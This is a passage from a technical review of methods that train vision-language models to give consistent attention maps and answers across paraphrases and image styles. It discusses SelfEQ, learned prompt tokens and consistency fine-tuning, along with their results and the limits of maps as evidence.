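*Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SelfEQ, a method that trains on the maps directly. SelfEQ trains ALBEF, a VLM that scores how well an image matches a text. ALBEF could find the frisbee in a photograph when the text was "frisbee" but not when it was "disc". To address this, SelfEQ uses a language model to replace the main noun in many phrases with a synonym, then trains ALBEF to produce similar Grad-CAM maps for both versions.

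With $G$ and $G'$ for the two maps and $N$ for the number of cells, the first loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-G'_{ij}\right)^2$$

Two blank maps make this loss zero, and so do two identical uniform maps. He and colleagues therefore add a shared region of interest, which contains every cell where $G_{ij}+G'_{ij}$ is at least $k = 0.8$. Within that region, with $\mu$ for a map's average and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, the second loss is

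$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cst}} = \sigma + \sigma' + \max\left(0,\tfrac{k}{2}-\mu\right) + \max\left(0,\tfrac{k}{2}-\mu'\right)$$

Suppose a cell on the frisbee has a value of 0.7 for "frisbee" and 0.2 for "disc". The sum is 0.9, so the cell belongs to the region, and training raises the weaker map there until its average over the region is at least 0.4. The familiar word helps the model locate the object when it is given the unfamiliar one. But the loss doesn't depend on where the object is, so if the bright cell were on a dog, training would pull both maps towards the dog.

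The second loss doesn't rule out every trivial solution either. If both maps have the value 0.5 in every cell, the region covers the whole image, the standard deviations are zero and both averages exceed 0.4, so both losses are zero. Training presumably avoids this in practice because it starts from a model with useful maps and keeps ALBEF's ordinary losses.

He and colleagues tested the maps with the pointing game, which counts a map as correct if its brightest point falls on the object. They report best scores of 84.07% on Flickr30k and 67.40% on ReferIt, which are 4.69 and 7.68 points above the original ALBEF. The two scores come from different models. The model trained on MS-COCO captions did best on Flickr30k but scored 62.75% on ReferIt, where the model trained on Visual Genome descriptions did best.

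| Training on Visual Genome | Flickr30k | ReferIt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.38% | 59.72% |
| Ordinary losses, original phrases | 78.75% | 65.86% |
| Ordinary losses, phrases and paraphrases | 78.05% | 64.57% |
| SelfEQ with only the similarity loss | 68.26% | 55.96% |
| SelfEQ with only the shared-region loss | 80.94% | 66.57% |
| SelfEQ with both | 81.90% | 67.40% |

On ReferIt, ordinary training accounts for 6.14 of the 7.68 points. SelfEQ improves on ordinary training by about 1.5 points on ReferIt and 3 on Flickr30k.

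The similarity loss alone made the maps much worse at locating objects, with a drop of 11 points on Flickr30k, so maps trained only to match each other can evidently highlight the wrong place. Most of SelfEQ's gain came from the shared region, and adding the similarity loss to it added less than one point on each dataset.

The paper shows examples of the steadier maps but gives no score for how closely the maps of two paraphrases agree. It also uses short phrases such as "a desk" rather than questions, and swaps only the main noun. Like the two earlier studies, it is now mainly of historical interest, because its base model doesn't generate answers the way current VLMs do.

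### Learned tokens for yes/no questions

Fan and colleagues applied a similar idea to current VLMs. They tried to make the map for a yes/no or multiple-choice question resemble the map for its open-ended version without changing the model's weights.

The method inserts eight extra tokens between the question and the instruction about how to answer. Each token is a vector of the same size as a word's, but it doesn't stand for any word. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions have separate sets of eight, for a total of about 57,000 trainable numbers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

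The training data are 10,000 questions about images, which a language model rewrote in all three formats. One loss rewards the correct answer. The other compares the attention rollouts for the constrained and open-ended questions. It penalises differences in total attention on the image and the KL divergence between the two maps, each rescaled to sum to one. Examples get more weight when the model is confident of the correct answer, because a map from a wrong answer would be a poor target.

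After training, box attention rose in both constrained formats, and fewer answers changed with the format. Accuracy mostly improved, but only slightly. Across five models and seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 scores rose, three stayed the same and five fell. All five models improved on V\*. The percentages suggest that the test had 233 questions, which would make the gains between one and seven questions.

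The largest loss was on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions designed to provoke false statements about images, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 71.50% to 68.77%. The other four models improved on HallusionBench, but GLM-4.1V fell from 88.52% to 87.24% on POPE, another test for false statements.

To find out whether the attention loss mattered, Fan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without it and averaged four of the benchmarks.

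| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No learned tokens | 62.45% |
| Eight tokens, both losses | 64.03% |
| Eight tokens, no attention loss | 62.61% |
| Eight tokens, no answer loss | 60.81% |
| Four tokens, both losses | 62.39% |
| Twelve tokens, both losses | 62.90% |
| Sixteen tokens, both losses | 62.72% |

The benefit of matching the attention depends on the number of tokens. With eight tokens, the attention loss accounts for 1.42 of the 1.58 points gained, and Fan and colleagues conclude that it is the main source of the improvement. With four tokens the same loss brought no gain, and with twelve or sixteen it brought less than half a point. Placing the eight tokens at the end of the prompt lowers the average to 62.73%. The attention loss therefore has about as large an effect as fairly arbitrary settings, and the comparisons behind those settings use the same benchmarks as the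 main results. Picking the best of several settings this way tends to exaggerate a gain.

The average gain of 1.58 points leaves out HallusionBench, where this model lost 2.73 points, and HRBench8k, where its score didn't change. Including both reduces the gain to 0.60 points.

The attention loss made the clearest difference on V\*. The model originally scored 66.95%, and after training it scored 69.53% with the attention loss and 65.67% without it. We would expect attention on the right place to help most with small targets in large photographs, as in V\*, but the difference of 3.86 points is only nine questions.

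The tokens correct for a change of question format, so none of this tests plain paraphrase. The approach also assumes that the open-ended map is the right one. If a yes/no question needs less detail from the image, training its map to match the open-ended one could make the map a worse guide to the evidence the question requires.

### Training for the answers alone

Other methods try to make the answers consistent, but not the maps. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjust the model separately for each test question. They give it several versions of the same input, such as four restyled copies of a picture, and then update its weights in a few small steps using two losses, neither of which uses the correct answer. One loss pulls the word probabilities for the versions together. The other trains the model to give the most common answer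 for every version.

On the restyled pictures from MM-R3, this had a large effect on consistency and usually a much smaller one on accuracy.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.96% | 33.90% | 9.61% | 17.94% |
| LLaVA-Next | 55.34% | 91.85% | 17.57% | 18.71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61.67% | 99.14% | 21.13% | 22.58% |

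After training, Qwen2-VL gave almost the same description for every style, but fewer than a quarter of its descriptions contained the right label. This follows from the method, because if a model calls the red chair "brown" in three versions of a picture and "red" in the fourth, the update trains it to say "brown" in all four.

A consistency of 99% may be too high. About 14% of the restyled pictures in MM-R3 had lost their original meaning, so a model that described every picture correctly should sometimes give inconsistent descriptions. The measure allows some differences in wording, but the update may also be suppressing real differences between the pictures.

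Results were better for reworded questions, where the picture stays the same and one answer should fit every version. Qwen2-VL's consistency rose from 65.78% to 93.60%, and its accuracy from 66.72% to 72.14%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used LoRA to train MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of reworded questions about chest X-rays. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a model and keeps its original weights fixed. At first, they trained these matrices only to give both wordings the same probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, so its answers to both wordings agreed perfectly, just as blank maps would in SelfEQ.

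They then added a loss for the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p)\right] - \log p(y) - \log p'(y)$$

$p$ and $p'$ are the yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, and $y$ is the correct answer. On 158 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 flips to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or by about three questions. On 250 questions from PadChest, a dataset not used in the training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

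The results reported for both methods cover answers and their probabilities, not maps, and include no test with the image removed. A model could become more consistent by ignoring the image altogether. Its accuracy would probably fall, so the PadChest result is somewhat reassuring. Half of the PadChest questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would score only 50%. But a model could do better than that without the image by learning which findings are common.

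Consistency training may make a model rely less on the image. Among the models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested with blank images, the one with the lowest flip rate also changed the fewest answers when the image was blank. In their later work, one form of consistency training tripled the share of MedGemma-4B's answers that were both consistent and unchanged without the image. The LoRA training did not change the vision encoder, but the added matrices act on every token in the language model, including image tokens, so it could have changed how the model uses the X-ray.

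### Matching maps across image styles

None of these methods trains a model to give matching maps for a photograph and its restyled copy. SelfEQ comes closest in that its training randomly turned some pictures grey and altered their colours, but its loss compares two phrases rather than two versions of a picture. Chou and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5 on MM-R3's training data raised consistency on restyled pictures from 18.96% to 50.94% and accuracy from 9.61% to 25.45%. Both scores were higher than with the test-time method, but the fine-tuning also trained only the answers, not the maps.

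A loss that matches maps across styles would be easy to write. It could use the KL divergence that Fan and colleagues use, with the photograph's map as the target for the painting's map. But the pairs would need the same checks as in a stability test. Otherwise the loss would train the map to stay on the red chair even in a sketch that no longer shows its color, and readers would lose a possible sign that the evidence is missing.

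Even with good pairs, matching the photograph's map makes sense only if that map is faithful, because training otherwise copies the map's errors to every style.

### What a trained map can still show

When a model hasn't been trained to make its maps agree, agreement between two maps is evidence that the answer depends on the marked region, because the maps could have differed. Training with a loss that rewards agreement may make the maps look better, but it weakens this evidence, because we then expect the maps to agree whether or not the answer depends on that region.

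Attention maps are especially vulnerable to this. If later layers hardly use a particular head's output, training can move that head's attention onto the chair while barely changing the answer. Attention rollout averages over all heads, so this shift raises box attention and lowers the loss. With learned tokens, the model's weights are fixed, which limits how far training can exploit such heads but doesn't prevent it.

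Gradient maps depend on the answer's score, so they are less prone to this problem. But a gradient can shrink towards zero across the whole image, which is one of the trivial solutions that SelfEQ's second loss is meant to prevent.

To restore the map's value as evidence, researchers need tests that the model was not trained to pass. The most direct is a deletion test, which for the method of Fan and colleagues would compare the original model, a version with learned tokens but no attention loss, and the full version. If, for example, hiding the chair changes 30% of the yes/no answers in all three, the attention loss has changed the map but not how often the answers depend on the chair. If the share rises to 40% only in the full version, and hiding a random region of the same size has no more effect than before, the new map reflects a real change in the model's reliance on the chair.

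An occlusion map can serve as a second check if the training used only attention or gradients. If attention has moved from the table to the chair but the occlusion map still highlights the table, the attention map has probably become less faithful.

The usual controls still apply. Asking a different question about the same image would show whether training has made all the maps alike, and swapping the image would show whether the model has learned to answer "Yes" every time.

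These tests should use new images and new kinds of rewording. Researchers should test a model trained on synonyms, as in SelfEQ, on questions with a different sentence structure, and a model trained on yes/no and multiple-choice questions on plain paraphrases of both types. They should also choose settings such as the number of learned tokens before testing. If they keep eight tokens because eight gave the best deletion score, they have made that score a training target too.
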